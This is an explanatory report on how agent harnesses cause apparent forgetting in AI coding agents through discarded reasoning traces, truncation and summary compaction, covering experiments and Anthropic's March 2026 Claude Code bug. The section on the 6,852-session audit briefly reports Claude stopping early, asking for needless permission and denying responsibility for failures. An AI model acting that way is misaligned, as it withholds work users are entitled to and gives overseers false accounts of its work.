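# How agent harnesses make capable AI models seem to forget, and how to tell a harness fault from a model limit

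## What a harness does and what it means for an agent to forget

An AI agent is a language model plus a harness, which is the software that builds the model's input, runs its tools, stores its history and controls when it stops. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known harnesses for programming. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through it over dozens or hundreds of steps, reading files, running commands and checking the results. On runs this long, agents sometimes behave as though they had lost track of their work.

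Suppose a coding agent has to fix a test that fails about one time in five. At step 12 it lengthens a timeout, runs the test repeatedly, still gets failures, and writes that the timeout is not the cause. At step 32 it again proposes lengthening the timeout, in much the same words and without mentioning the earlier attempt. "Apparent forgetting" is a safer description than the usual "the model forgot", because it covers any behaviour that looks like lost memory and leaves the cause open. The model may have ignored the record of step 12, or the harness may never have sent it.

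When an agent forgets something, the harness may be at fault, because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. The context is the text and other input that the model receives on one call. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, so they hold general knowledge about timeouts but nothing about step 12. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the context to a "working memory", separate from the model's training data. An agent "remembers" something within a task only because the harness sends it to the model again.

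OpenAI's *Conversation state* calls each text-generation request "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation every time. Both companies can also store a conversation on their own servers, though Anthropic's version is still in beta and keeps the conversation for only five minutes after the last request. Even then, the model needs the history as input. When a developer chains requests through OpenAI's servers, for instance, OpenAI bills all the earlier input again.

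Anthropic adds that the earlier turns need not have come from Claude, because a developer can write them. The model has no private record to check the history against. If the harness sends a version that omits step 12, the next output will follow from that version.

### One turn of the loop

In *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), De Macedo defines a harness by four parts: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model following instructions. This definition excludes the evaluation harness, a program that runs a finished system on benchmark tasks and scores it. In this report, "harness" always means the software that runs the agent.

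Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows OpenAI's harness through a small job, adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. One pass goes like this:

1. The harness builds the context. Codex gathers its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on what the agent may do on this machine, any instructions the user keeps on file, and the current folder. The user's request comes last.
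2. The harness calls the model. Software on the server converts the text into tokens, numbered word pieces, and the model produces new tokens one after another. In Bolin's example the output contains a reasoning trace, which is text a model writes to itself before it answers or calls a tool, and a request to run the command that prints the README.
3. The harness runs the tool. The model has only asked for the command; Codex executes it and collects what it prints.
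4. The harness records the result. Codex appends the reasoning trace (in encrypted form), the request and the file's contents to the list it sent before, and calls the model again with the longer list.

The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of asking for another tool. If the user replies, the harness sends the model the whole list again with the reply at the end. Each new prompt therefore begins with an exact copy of the old one. Codex's developers want this because the server runs faster when it can reuse its earlier computation on the repeated part. As long as the harness only appends to the list, step 12 is also still in the prompt at step 32.

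Appending cannot go on forever because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in and produce in one call. Instructions, tool descriptions, messages, tool results, images and the model's new output, including its reasoning, all count towards it. Anthropic's current flagship models have a window of a million tokens, which Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The window size also depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Opus 4.8 has the full million tokens through Anthropic's API but 500,000 in the chat application.

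Even a million-token context window can fill up while an agent works on one bug. Bolin points out that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Each call may return a long file or log. When the window runs short of space, the harness has to remove something. Truncation deletes part of the history or of a tool's output. Compaction replaces older history with a shorter version, usually a summary, from which the agent continues. Codex compacts automatically once the token count passes a threshold. After either operation, the context is no longer a complete record of the run.

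Two lines of notation make the division of labour exact. They simplify the formulas of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, a comparison of several models across several harnesses:

c_t = Context(g, o, μ)

y_t ∼ M(· | c_t)

Here t is the step number and g is the goal the user set. The observations o are the tool results and other feedback up to that step, in the form the harness has given them. The symbol μ (mu) stands for the summaries, notes and file pointers that the harness stores. "Context" is the harness's procedure for selecting and arranging all this, and c_t is the resulting context. M is the model and y_t is its output. The sign ∼ means "is a random draw from", and M(· | c_t) is the set of probabilities the model assigns to all possible outputs, given that context.

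The output at step t is conditioned only on c_t, so the goal, the observations and the stored records can affect it only through c_t. Even a perfect log on disk doesn't help the agent if the harness never loads it into c_t. The output is also sampled at random, so the same context can produce the timeout proposal on one call and something better on the next. A single lapse is therefore weak evidence about either the model or the harness.

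### Four things called forgetting

People use "forgetting" for at least four different events. In the simplest, the information was missing from the model's context. The harness may have deleted step 12 to save space, or searched its stored notes and loaded the wrong ones. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls this Insufficient Context in its catalogue of agent failures.

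Information can also reach the model in altered form. A summary of the first twenty steps might say "adjusted the timeout, test still unreliable", which records the action but omits the conclusion drawn from it. This can do more harm than missing information, because a model that receives a misleadingly complete summary has less reason to check what happened.

Alternatively, the full record of step 12 is in the context, but the model doesn't use it. Bi and colleagues call this Context Miss. They list Step Loop, the repeating of earlier steps without justification, as a separate failure. An observer of the timeout case would report a Step Loop, which either a missing record or an ignored one could produce. Repeating a step is not a Step Loop if there is a good reason for it. If the agent had rewritten the surrounding code at step 25, trying the timeout again might be sensible and not a sign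 of forgetting.

Researchers also use "forgetting" for a different problem, in which further training changes a model's weights and erodes skills it learned earlier.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly different categories, classing information as missing, degraded, buried or polluted. The first two correspond to information that never arrived and information that arrived altered. Buried information is present under a mass of other text, which makes it harder to say whether the harness or the model is at fault. The paper attributes this failure to the harness, since a harness that sent less clutter might have prevented it, but the model did receive the information and did not use it.

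### Harness faults and model limits

One way to tell a harness fault from a model limit is to put the missing information back. A harness fault is a failure that disappears when the harness delivers, unaltered, the information it had dropped or distorted. A model limit is a failure that persists even though the needed information is in the context, intact and readable. In the timeout case, the test is to restore the record of step 12, word for word, to the context of step 32 and call the model again. If the model no longer makes the proposal, the harness was at fault. If it still does, or if the record was already in the context, the failure is a model limit.

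Under these definitions, failing to use information buried in the context counts as a model limit, even if a tidier harness would have prevented the failure. Harnesses often compensate for model weaknesses without removing them. Because model outputs are sampled randomly, the comparison also needs several calls with each version of the context. Li and colleagues hold everything before a chosen decision fixed, edit only the context at that decision, and sample repeatedly from the original and edited versions. Rerunning the whole task would take more compute and give weaker evidence about the edit's effect, since two long runs can differ for unrelated reasons.

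The final outcome cannot replace this test. Suppose three runs all end with the timeout patch in place, the test still unreliable and a score of zero. In one run the harness had deleted step 12, in another a summary had garbled it, and in the last it was complete in the context. A success is no more informative, because an agent that has lost step 12 can repeat the experiment, reach the same conclusion and move on, having wasted only time and tokens.

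Published accounts disagree about the cause of this symptom. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) classes "repeating already-failed actions" as a long-context failure, a shortfall in the model's capability. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), when the same model runs in different production harnesses, failures such as looping on failed commands vary with the harness's design rather than the model family. Each may be right about some runs, but to explain the timeout case, somebody has to find out what was in the context at step 32.

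Reading the trajectory, the full record of the run, is of limited help because a reader who sees step 12 there easily assumes that the model saw it too. It is better to compare the failure with what the harness actually supplied. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) does this for systems that answer questions from stored memories. It classifies a case as a retrieval failure if no relevant memory reached the model, and as a utilization failure if one did and the answer was still wrong. Even this comparison may not identify the cause, because a model that never received the record of step 12 might have ignored it anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, make the general point that one cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it by reading a finished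 transcript.

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) reports a restoration test on a personal assistant that combined the model GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from conversations and looks them up later. In a typical case, a user reveals a peanut allergy while asking for help with an email, and the assistant later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. The test covered 722 cases in which the assistant could state the user's preference when asked directly but failed to act on it. The researchers first put the original passage of conversation into the context, which repaired 30.7% of the failures. They then put in a bare statement of the preference, which repaired another 53.0%. The remaining 16.2% still failed.

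The 30.7% are harness faults by the definition above, and the 16.2% are clearly model limits. The large middle group is harder to classify. These cases are model limits too, because the passage was intact in the context and the model did not extract the preference from it, but a harness that had stored the bare statement would have prevented them. GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, so the proportions are weak evidence about current models. They also varied with how the user had expressed the preference. Restoring the passage repaired 48.7% of failures where the user had stated the preference outright and 11.3% where it came up in passing. The sample also left out every preference the assistant could not recall on request, and those probably account for most of the lost information.

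Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mem2ActBench*, found a similar mixture in tasks where an agent must fill in the details of a tool call from old conversations. With the best ordinary search over those conversations, the agent scored about 31 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and wrong details. Giving it the correct memories raised the score to about 54. Lost information therefore accounted for about 23 points of the shortfall, but not for the errors that remained. The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models, which are also old by now.

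### Where information can go missing

A harness handles information at many points, and at each of them something can drop out or change:

- Earlier reasoning traces. The harness, or the provider's server, may discard them, so that the agent's actions stay in the history and its reasons do not.
- The long history. Truncation can delete the step that mattered, and compaction can keep the step while losing its point.
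- Tool results on their way in. A harness may cut a long log before the line with the error, or pass on a failure as if it were a success.
- Edits on their way out. The model's output is only a proposal. If the harness misreads its format, the change to the file may differ from the one the model wrote, or never happen.
- Notes and memory outside the context. Somebody or something has to write them, find them again and load them at the right moment.
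- Handovers between agents. An agent that takes on part of a job may receive only a short brief, and the agent that delegated it may get back only a short report.

*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further flaw, which makes all of these harder to find. Some harnesses do not log the requests they send to the model, so their owners can see at which step the agent repeated itself but cannot recover what was in its context at the time.

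## Discarding the model's earlier reasoning

A harness can drop the model's reasoning traces but keep the rest of the history, including commands, edits and tool results, in the context. The model then no longer has its reasons for each step, but the run continues without an error message.

### How a harness keeps or loses the traces

An agent reasons again after each tool result instead of doing all its reasoning at the start. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, calls this interleaved thinking and writes a run as a sequence:

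τ = (r_1, a_1, o_1, r_2, a_2, o_2, …)

Here r is a reasoning trace, a is an action such as a tool call, and o is the tool's output. With retained reasoning, the harness adds all three to the history after every step:

H_{t+1} = H_t ⊕ (r_t, a_t) ⊕ o_t

H_t is the history at step t, and ⊕ means "followed by". A harness that discards the traces builds a shorter history:

H_{t+1} = H_t ⊕ a_t ⊕ o_t

When the harness discards the model's earlier reasoning, the model still reasons before each action. But it starts each time from a record of only actions and results, so it has to work out its earlier conclusions again.

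Companies that sell access to models handle the traces differently. OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface has no way to send reasoning back to the model, according to MiniMax (2025). OpenAI's newer Responses interface returns the reasoning as separate items, encrypted where the content is sensitive, and the harness includes them in its next request, according to Cursor, a company whose code editor has its own agent harness. Codex also sends reasoning back this way.

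Anthropic's interface returns "thinking blocks", but users can't read the model's full reasoning in them. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, searched his Claude Code logs for the model's reasoning and found a 600-character signature and no text. According to Anthropic's documentation, the signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form, Anthropic holds the key, and any readable text is only a summary.

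Hiding a trace from the user is therefore different from discarding it. If the harness sends the encrypted block back, the model can use reasoning that nobody outside the company can read. But encryption makes faults harder to investigate, because a developer can check that a block is present but not what it contains.

Many harnesses lose the traces by accident. The simplest mistake is to save the model's visible message and tool call but leave out the reasoning. About a week after releasing M2, MiniMax complained that many applications did this even when their interface could carry the reasoning. Others connected to M2 through OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which had no field for the reasoning, so MiniMax made its own version of the format with that field added.

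Harnesses and providers also discard reasoning on purpose. Traces are long, and every later call has to process them again, so clearing old ones saves money and time. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* that DeepSeek V4, for instance, keeps earlier reasoning only when it is working with tools, not in ordinary conversation.

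### A run without its reasons

Take the unreliable test again, and suppose that this time the agent records its conclusions only in its reasoning traces. The full history might look like this:

| Step | Reasoning trace | Action | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A slow server could explain the failures. If so, a longer timeout will cure them. | Raise the timeout from 5 to 30 seconds and run the test 50 times | 10 runs fail |
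| 13 | Still one in five, so the timeout is not the cause. Put it back to 5 at the end. Another test may be writing to the same temporary file. | Search the tests for the file's name | Two tests use the file |
| 14 | If the shared file is the cause, the test should pass when it runs alone. | Run the test alone 50 times | No run fails |

Without the column of reasoning traces, the context at step 15 contains three actions and three results. A capable model can reconstruct a lot from these. For example, ten failures in 50 runs with the longer timeout are strong evidence that the timeout was not the problem. A less careful model might miss this and raise the timeout again.

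The plan to put the timeout back to 5 seconds is harder to recover, because nothing else in the record implies it. The agent will probably finish with the timeout still at 30. A reviewer who sees that the agent left in a change its own test showed to be useless might well conclude that the model forgot.

### The Claude Code bug of March 2026

Claude Code had this kind of fault for about two weeks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from 23 April, explains how it happened.

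Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history. Like Codex, it relies on the server to reuse its computation on the repeated part of each prompt, which Anthropic calls prompt caching. The server discards this saved work after a period of inactivity, so a user who returns from a long break has to pay to process the whole history again. To reduce that cost, Anthropic's engineers planned for Claude Code to clear the old reasoning from the first request after a session had been idle for more than an hour. The cache would be empty by then anyway, so the request would cost less with fewer tokens. Later requests would include the full reasoning history again.

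The change went out on 26 March. It used a setting in Anthropic's API that keeps the most recent block of reasoning and discards earlier blocks. Claude Code should have applied the setting once, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session.

Each new turn cleared the reasoning that had built up since the last one, so the loss compounded as the user went on working. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, that also started a new turn and cleared the reasoning behind the unfinished work. Claude kept editing files and running commands, but "increasingly without memory of why", in Anthropic's words. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

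The bug also cancelled the saving the engineers had intended. Prompts kept losing blocks that the previous ones had contained, so the server repeatedly redid its work. Anthropic believes this is why some users complained during the same period that they were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected.

The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions resumed after more than an hour idle, which few tests are likely to include. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One changed how messages were queued and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had.

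Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. Its engineers later reran their automated code reviewer on the faulty change. The reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code, but not with Opus 4.6.

Willison (2026), a developer who writes about language models, took the postmortem to mean that the harness was to blame, not the models. For this bug, the evidence supports him. Anthropic found nothing wrong with its API or the servers that run the models, and it considers the problem solved now that Claude Code has resumed sending the earlier reasoning. But it hasn't published a measurement of how much the bug lowered the quality of Claude's work, or a comparison of the same sessions with and without the missing reasoning.

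According to the postmortem, two other changes caused part of the decline without removing anything from the history. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long Claude reasons, from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Users disliked the results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The three changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a general but erratic decline.

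### The audit of 6,852 sessions

Complaints about Claude Code began weeks before the clearing bug existed. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The executive made the complaint in a GitHub issue, posted from an account that PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links to Stella Laurenzo.

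*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) is a copy of the issue, which contained an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. The programmer Ben Vanik supplied the logs from his own work on systems software between 30 January and 1 April. Claude Opus 4.6 analysed them and wrote the text.

The audit's main claim is that Claude had begun to reason less. From 12 March the logs contained no readable reasoning, so the audit estimated its length from the encrypted signatures. In 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and readable text, the two lengths correlated at 0.971. By this estimate, the median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 later that month and 560 in the first days of March.

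Claude's behaviour changed over the same weeks. Up to 12 February, it read 6.6 files for every edit it made. Between 8 and 23 March, it read 2.0. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. benvanik also reports that a script caught Claude stopping early, asking for needless permission or denying responsibility for a failure 173 times after 8 March, and never before then.

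The audit linked the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Because the estimated reasoning lengths varied with the time of day, it also inferred that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to server load. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, and attributed the shorter traces to two other changes. On 9 February Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets Opus 4.6 vary the length of its reasoning from task to task, and in early March it had lowered the default effort. Vanik answered that he had adaptive thinking switched off and effort set to maximum. Fortune (2026) was still reporting Cherny's explanation on 14 April, four days after Anthropic fixed the clearing bug.

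The postmortem confirmed the decline that the audit reported. The lower effort setting, which Anthropic now calls the wrong trade-off, took effect four days before the start of what the audit identified as the worst period. But the postmortem does not support the theory of rationing by load or explain the shorter traces of late February. Adaptive thinking would explain those traces in most users' sessions, but not in Vanik's if he had switched it off by then.

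The clearing bug can explain very little of what the audit measured, because Anthropic released it on 26 March and Vanik's logs end on 1 April. The audit mostly concerned reasoning that Claude never produced, whereas the bug removed reasoning it had produced. Either problem can make an agent careless and repetitive. The session files would probably not have shown the difference, because Claude Code had Anthropic's server do the clearing and the copies on the user's disk could have stayed complete.

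There are also reasons to be cautious about the audit's numbers, which come from one person whose way of working changed during the period. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. The ratio of reads to edits had already fallen from 21.8 in the last week of January to 6.3 in the first week of February, well inside what the audit calls the good period. The script's count of zero before 8 March means little, because Vanik wrote the script in response to the behaviour it catches.

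### Experiments that remove the traces

Neither the postmortem nor the audit measures how discarding reasoning affects performance. Several groups have tested this by running the same model on the same tasks with and without the traces, but their results conflict. That disagreement matters for any comparison of scores across harnesses, including the dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

MiniMax ran M2 on five benchmarks with its reasoning retained and with the reasoning from earlier turns removed:

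| Benchmark | Type of task | Retained | Removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² | Customer service, with tools and a simulated user | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | General questions that require tools | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | Web research | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real bugs in open-source software | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

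MiniMax gives no margins of error, and it had a reason to want a large effect because it was trying to persuade developers to fix harnesses that made M2 look bad. The 23-point gap is too big to dismiss for these reasons, but the 2.2-point gap on SWE-bench Verified could be chance. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a similar experiment without giving scores. It lists software engineering among the areas with particularly large gains, whereas software engineering gained least in the published scores.

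Cursor reports that performance dropped 30% when it removed the reasoning traces from GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for agentic coding. Without its traces, the model often lost subgoals, called tools in the wrong order or worked out the same things repeatedly. Cursor therefore added an alert that triggers when its harness fails to pass the traces on.

Cursor contrasts its result with one from OpenAI, which saw a drop of only 3% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench. The drop for GPT-5-Codex was about ten times as large, but Cursor measured it on its own internal benchmark, so the two figures don't show how much more GPT-5-Codex depends on its traces. M2 also lost about 3% on SWE-bench Verified, so some of the contrast may come from SWE-bench and not from the models. All three models are about a year old or more, and nobody has published the same comparison for the current flagships.

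### Experiments in which the traces made little difference

In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 80 tasks from WorkBuddyBench, a collection of long assignments in coding, office work, security and the web. When they deleted the reasoning from every completed step but kept the actions and results, the average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8 and the agent processed 63% fewer tokens.

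Most of that improvement came from the 20 security tasks, where the score rose from 44 to 67. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens raised the security score almost as much, to 64. Such a small deletion is unlikely to have removed much information, useful or harmful, which suggests that something else was wrong with the baseline runs. Deleting all the reasoning left the coding score at 69 and raised the office work score by 3 points.

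With 20 tasks in each group, a few points either way mean little. Results for Wang and colleagues' compression method show how unstable scores from such small groups are. The method uses a second model to find the most predictable passages of reasoning and deletes about 80% of the passages. It gained 19.5 points on the 20 web tasks but lost 2.2 on all 70 web tasks in the full benchmark. Its average over the full benchmark of 260 tasks rose by 1.9 points, but the whole increase came from security tasks, and the average on the other 200 tasks fell by about 4.4. The study is decent evidence that this agent could do without its old reasoning in many coding and office tasks, but poor evidence that deleting reasoning makes agents better.

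Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach and added earlier reasoning to conversations that normally omit it. They had Qwen3.8-Flash talk to simulated partners in four settings. It pursued private goals in social scenes, gave emotional support, asked for charitable donations and haggled over second-hand goods. They ran every conversation three times.

Retaining the model's earlier reasoning helped only in haggling, where the buyer's margin rose from 0.51 to 0.57 on a scale where 0 is midway between the two sides' target prices and 1 is the buyer's own target. The average donation barely changed, from 68 cents to 67. The score for social goals fell from 8.19 to 8.01, which is within the variation between runs, and the score for emotional support fell from 1.69 to 1.61 out of 4.

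The model did best when Chen and colleagues presented the same conversations as a series of tool calls, with the partner's replies arriving as tool results. All four scores rose, and the haggling margin reached 0.73. The model also had its earlier reasoning in this format, so the reasoning traces cannot explain why it did better than in the ordinary conversation that retained them. The study did not test the tool format without the traces, so it is unknown whether they helped.

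### Why the results differ

Wang and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace matters for as long as it is the only record of a conclusion. Once the agent has put the conclusion into a file or a tool has confirmed it, the model can get it from there. They tested this by stopping an office task partway through and resuming it from the same point under different conditions. The work scored 0.872 with all the earlier reasoning in place and 0.675 with none of it. When they repeated the comparison at a point where the agent had already written the relevant code to disk, the score was 0.759 with or without the earlier reasoning, although the model produced two and a half times as much new reasoning when the earlier reasoning was deleted.

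They also examined 265 points in 31 tasks. When a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, the agent later replanned, reasoned further or worked something out again 67% of the time, compared with 36% when the conclusion was also recorded elsewhere. Within the same task, the difference was about 20 percentage points, but the interval ran from 1 to 37, so its size is very uncertain.

This would explain why SWE-bench scores fall so little. An agent that fixes a bug leaves its work in the code, and the tests show whether the fix is right. An agent searching the web may rule out a dozen candidates but record its reasons only in its traces, which fits the larger loss on BrowseComp. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues studied, both sides' words remain in the history, and there may be little else to remember. Tau² fits this explanation less well, because it also consists of conversation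 and tool calls that stay on the record, yet M2 lost more there than anywhere else.

Training probably matters too. MiniMax fine-tuned M2 on runs that interleave reasoning with tool calls, so a history without reasoning is unlike what M2 learned from. The same may be true of GPT-5-Codex, whose usual harness keeps the traces. Ordinary chat histories usually omit old reasoning, and a model that has learned to work without it may gain nothing when a harness puts it back. DeepSeek designed V4-Flash to keep its reasoning during tool use, but the model did about as well on coding tasks without it, which doesn't fit this explanation well. None of these studies varied the training and the task separately, so we don't know how much each contributes.

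In Wang and colleagues' office task, keeping only the latest block of reasoning scored 0.872, the same as keeping everything, while deleting only the latest block lowered the score to 0.760. Claude Code's faulty setting normally kept the latest block, but deleted it too when a user sent a message in the middle of a task. If Claude behaves in the same way as the model in the study, the bug would have done most of its damage in those cases. This is a guess based on one office task and a different model, but Anthropic could check it by replaying the affected sessions.

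## Truncating and summarising a long history

On a long run, the commands, tool results and messages outgrow the context window even if the harness drops every reasoning trace.

### Why harnesses shorten the history

A harness that never shortens the history will eventually send a request too long for the model to accept, which ends the run. A bigger context window postpones this, but each call costs more, and models recall information less reliably from long contexts.

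In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) ran SWE-agent, an open-source harness, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With the model Qwen3-Coder 480B, a task cost $1.29 on average when the history was left to grow freely. Two methods of shortening the history cut this to $0.61 and $0.64, and the agent still solved about as many tasks.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the harness discards no longer reaches the model. An agent can often recover it by reading a file again or rerunning a command, but only if it realises that something is missing. A remark the user made earlier may exist only in the discarded history, in which case the agent can't recover it.

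### How each method works

Rolling truncation deletes the oldest messages once the history passes a fixed length, and keeps the newest ones word for word.

Suppose the window has 90,000 tokens free and each step adds 3,000. Thirty steps fit, so the first observation disappears at step 31. If each step added 5,000 tokens, only 18 would fit. In the timeout example, the record of step 12 would then disappear at step 30, two steps before the agent proposed the longer timeout again.

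The oldest messages usually include the user's request, so an agent whose harness deletes them first can lose its goal as well as its early results. Some harnesses therefore keep the start of the history and delete from the middle. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 scores also involves a truncation rule.

Clearing old tool results, or observation masking, is more selective. The harness keeps the messages and tool calls but replaces each old result with a short placeholder. This saves a lot of space, because tool results make up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, built a typical version into OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. After every turn, this version keeps the last exchange and the newest 40,000 tokens of tool output, and clears older results if that would free at least 20,000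 tokens.

After clearing, the agent in the timeout example could still see that it had raised the timeout and run the test 50 times, but not that ten runs had failed, unless it had written that down. The usual symptom is that the agent opens the same file or runs the same command again. Clearing only slows the growth of the history, so a very long run also needs another method.

Compaction by summary replaces most or all of the history at once, usually when the context reaches 90 to 95% of the window. The harness prompts a model, normally the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far, then starts a fresh context from the summary. In Pi, another open-source coding harness, the summary has separate headings for the goal, constraints, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical context.

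The summariser must choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. Summaries tend to keep goals and recent progress, but they are more likely to lose exact wording, reasons, rejected ideas, and the distinction between tested conclusions and hunches. An agent with a bad summary may continue fluently while reopening a settled question or relying on something it never checked.

Some providers compact the history themselves and return a result that developers cannot read. According to Bolin, when the history passes the token threshold, Codex has OpenAI's server compact it and receives a shorter list containing an encrypted item. A developer can therefore tell that something was lost only from what the agent does next, or by asking it about the earlier work.

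### Comparing the methods on the same models

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared clearing with summarising on five model configurations. One version of SWE-agent cleared tool results more than ten turns old. The other summarised 21 turns at a time and kept the latest ten in full. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Full history | Old results cleared | Summaries |
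|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

In the first four rows, the solve rates differ by less than the margins of error, which are three to four points either way. The paper concludes that neither method significantly reduced performance, but it marks both drops for the model in the last row as significant, including a nine-point drop with summaries.

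Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning took 52 turns on average with summaries and 44 with clearing. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent give up, though they did not test this.

The best settings depended on the harness. When the researchers moved the ten-turn rule to a harness called OpenHands, performance fell sharply and recovered only after they widened the window. They think this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in its history, which use up turns in the window, while SWE-agent removes some of them.

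Salle and colleagues tested three models that are now old, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, in OpenCode on tasks long enough to need many compactions. No alternative did better than an ordinary summary by the agent's own model, and some did worse. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.59 with its own summaries. Its score fell to 0.43 when the harness removed its reasoning before summarising, and fell by the same amount when a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries. Haiku's summaries lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to 0.18 but made no clear difference to Opus 4.6's.

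The researchers also tried saving the full history to a file that the agent could open. This didn't improve the scores, even though the agent could look up anything that compaction had removed, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell to about 0.24. Each PaperBench score comes from two runs on each of three papers and leaves out runs without a valid submission, so only the large differences mean much.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted often or rarely. With a threshold of 160,000 tokens, the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run. With 380,000, all three models averaged two compactions or fewer. GPT-5.3-Codex, however, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens up. OpenAI has also found that repeated compaction lowered Codex's accuracy.

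This is the best evidence that a capable model can work through many compactions, but Salle and colleagues think the benchmarks make it look easier than it is. In these benchmarks, the goal never changes, no user intervenes, and the agent's progress is in files it can reread.

Search agents keep less of their work on disk. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cleared all but the five most recent sets of search results and compared accuracy with and without clearing. The largest gain from clearing was 11.7 points, for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a good search engine. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 70.0% to 78.0% on the xBench questions but fell from 72.8% to 68.0% on GAIA.

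They argue that clearing helps a model that struggles to pick out the evidence, because it removes clutter and frees space for more searches. Clearing is more likely to hurt a model that already does this well. On a third benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B made 69 extra tool calls per question after clearing, and its score rose by 0.1 points. Some of the pattern could be chance, because a lucky score with the full history also makes clearing look worse.

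Agents that operate a desktop face the same choice with screenshots. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, Huawei's openJiuwen Team (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 93 multi-application tasks. Their full harness, which keeps the last three screenshots, scored 83.19 out of 93. It scored 77.08 when changed to keep only the latest screenshot and 78.08 when changed to keep them all. The team argues that an agent with one screenshot can no longer see the window it is copying from, while an agent with every screenshot has to work out which are out of date.

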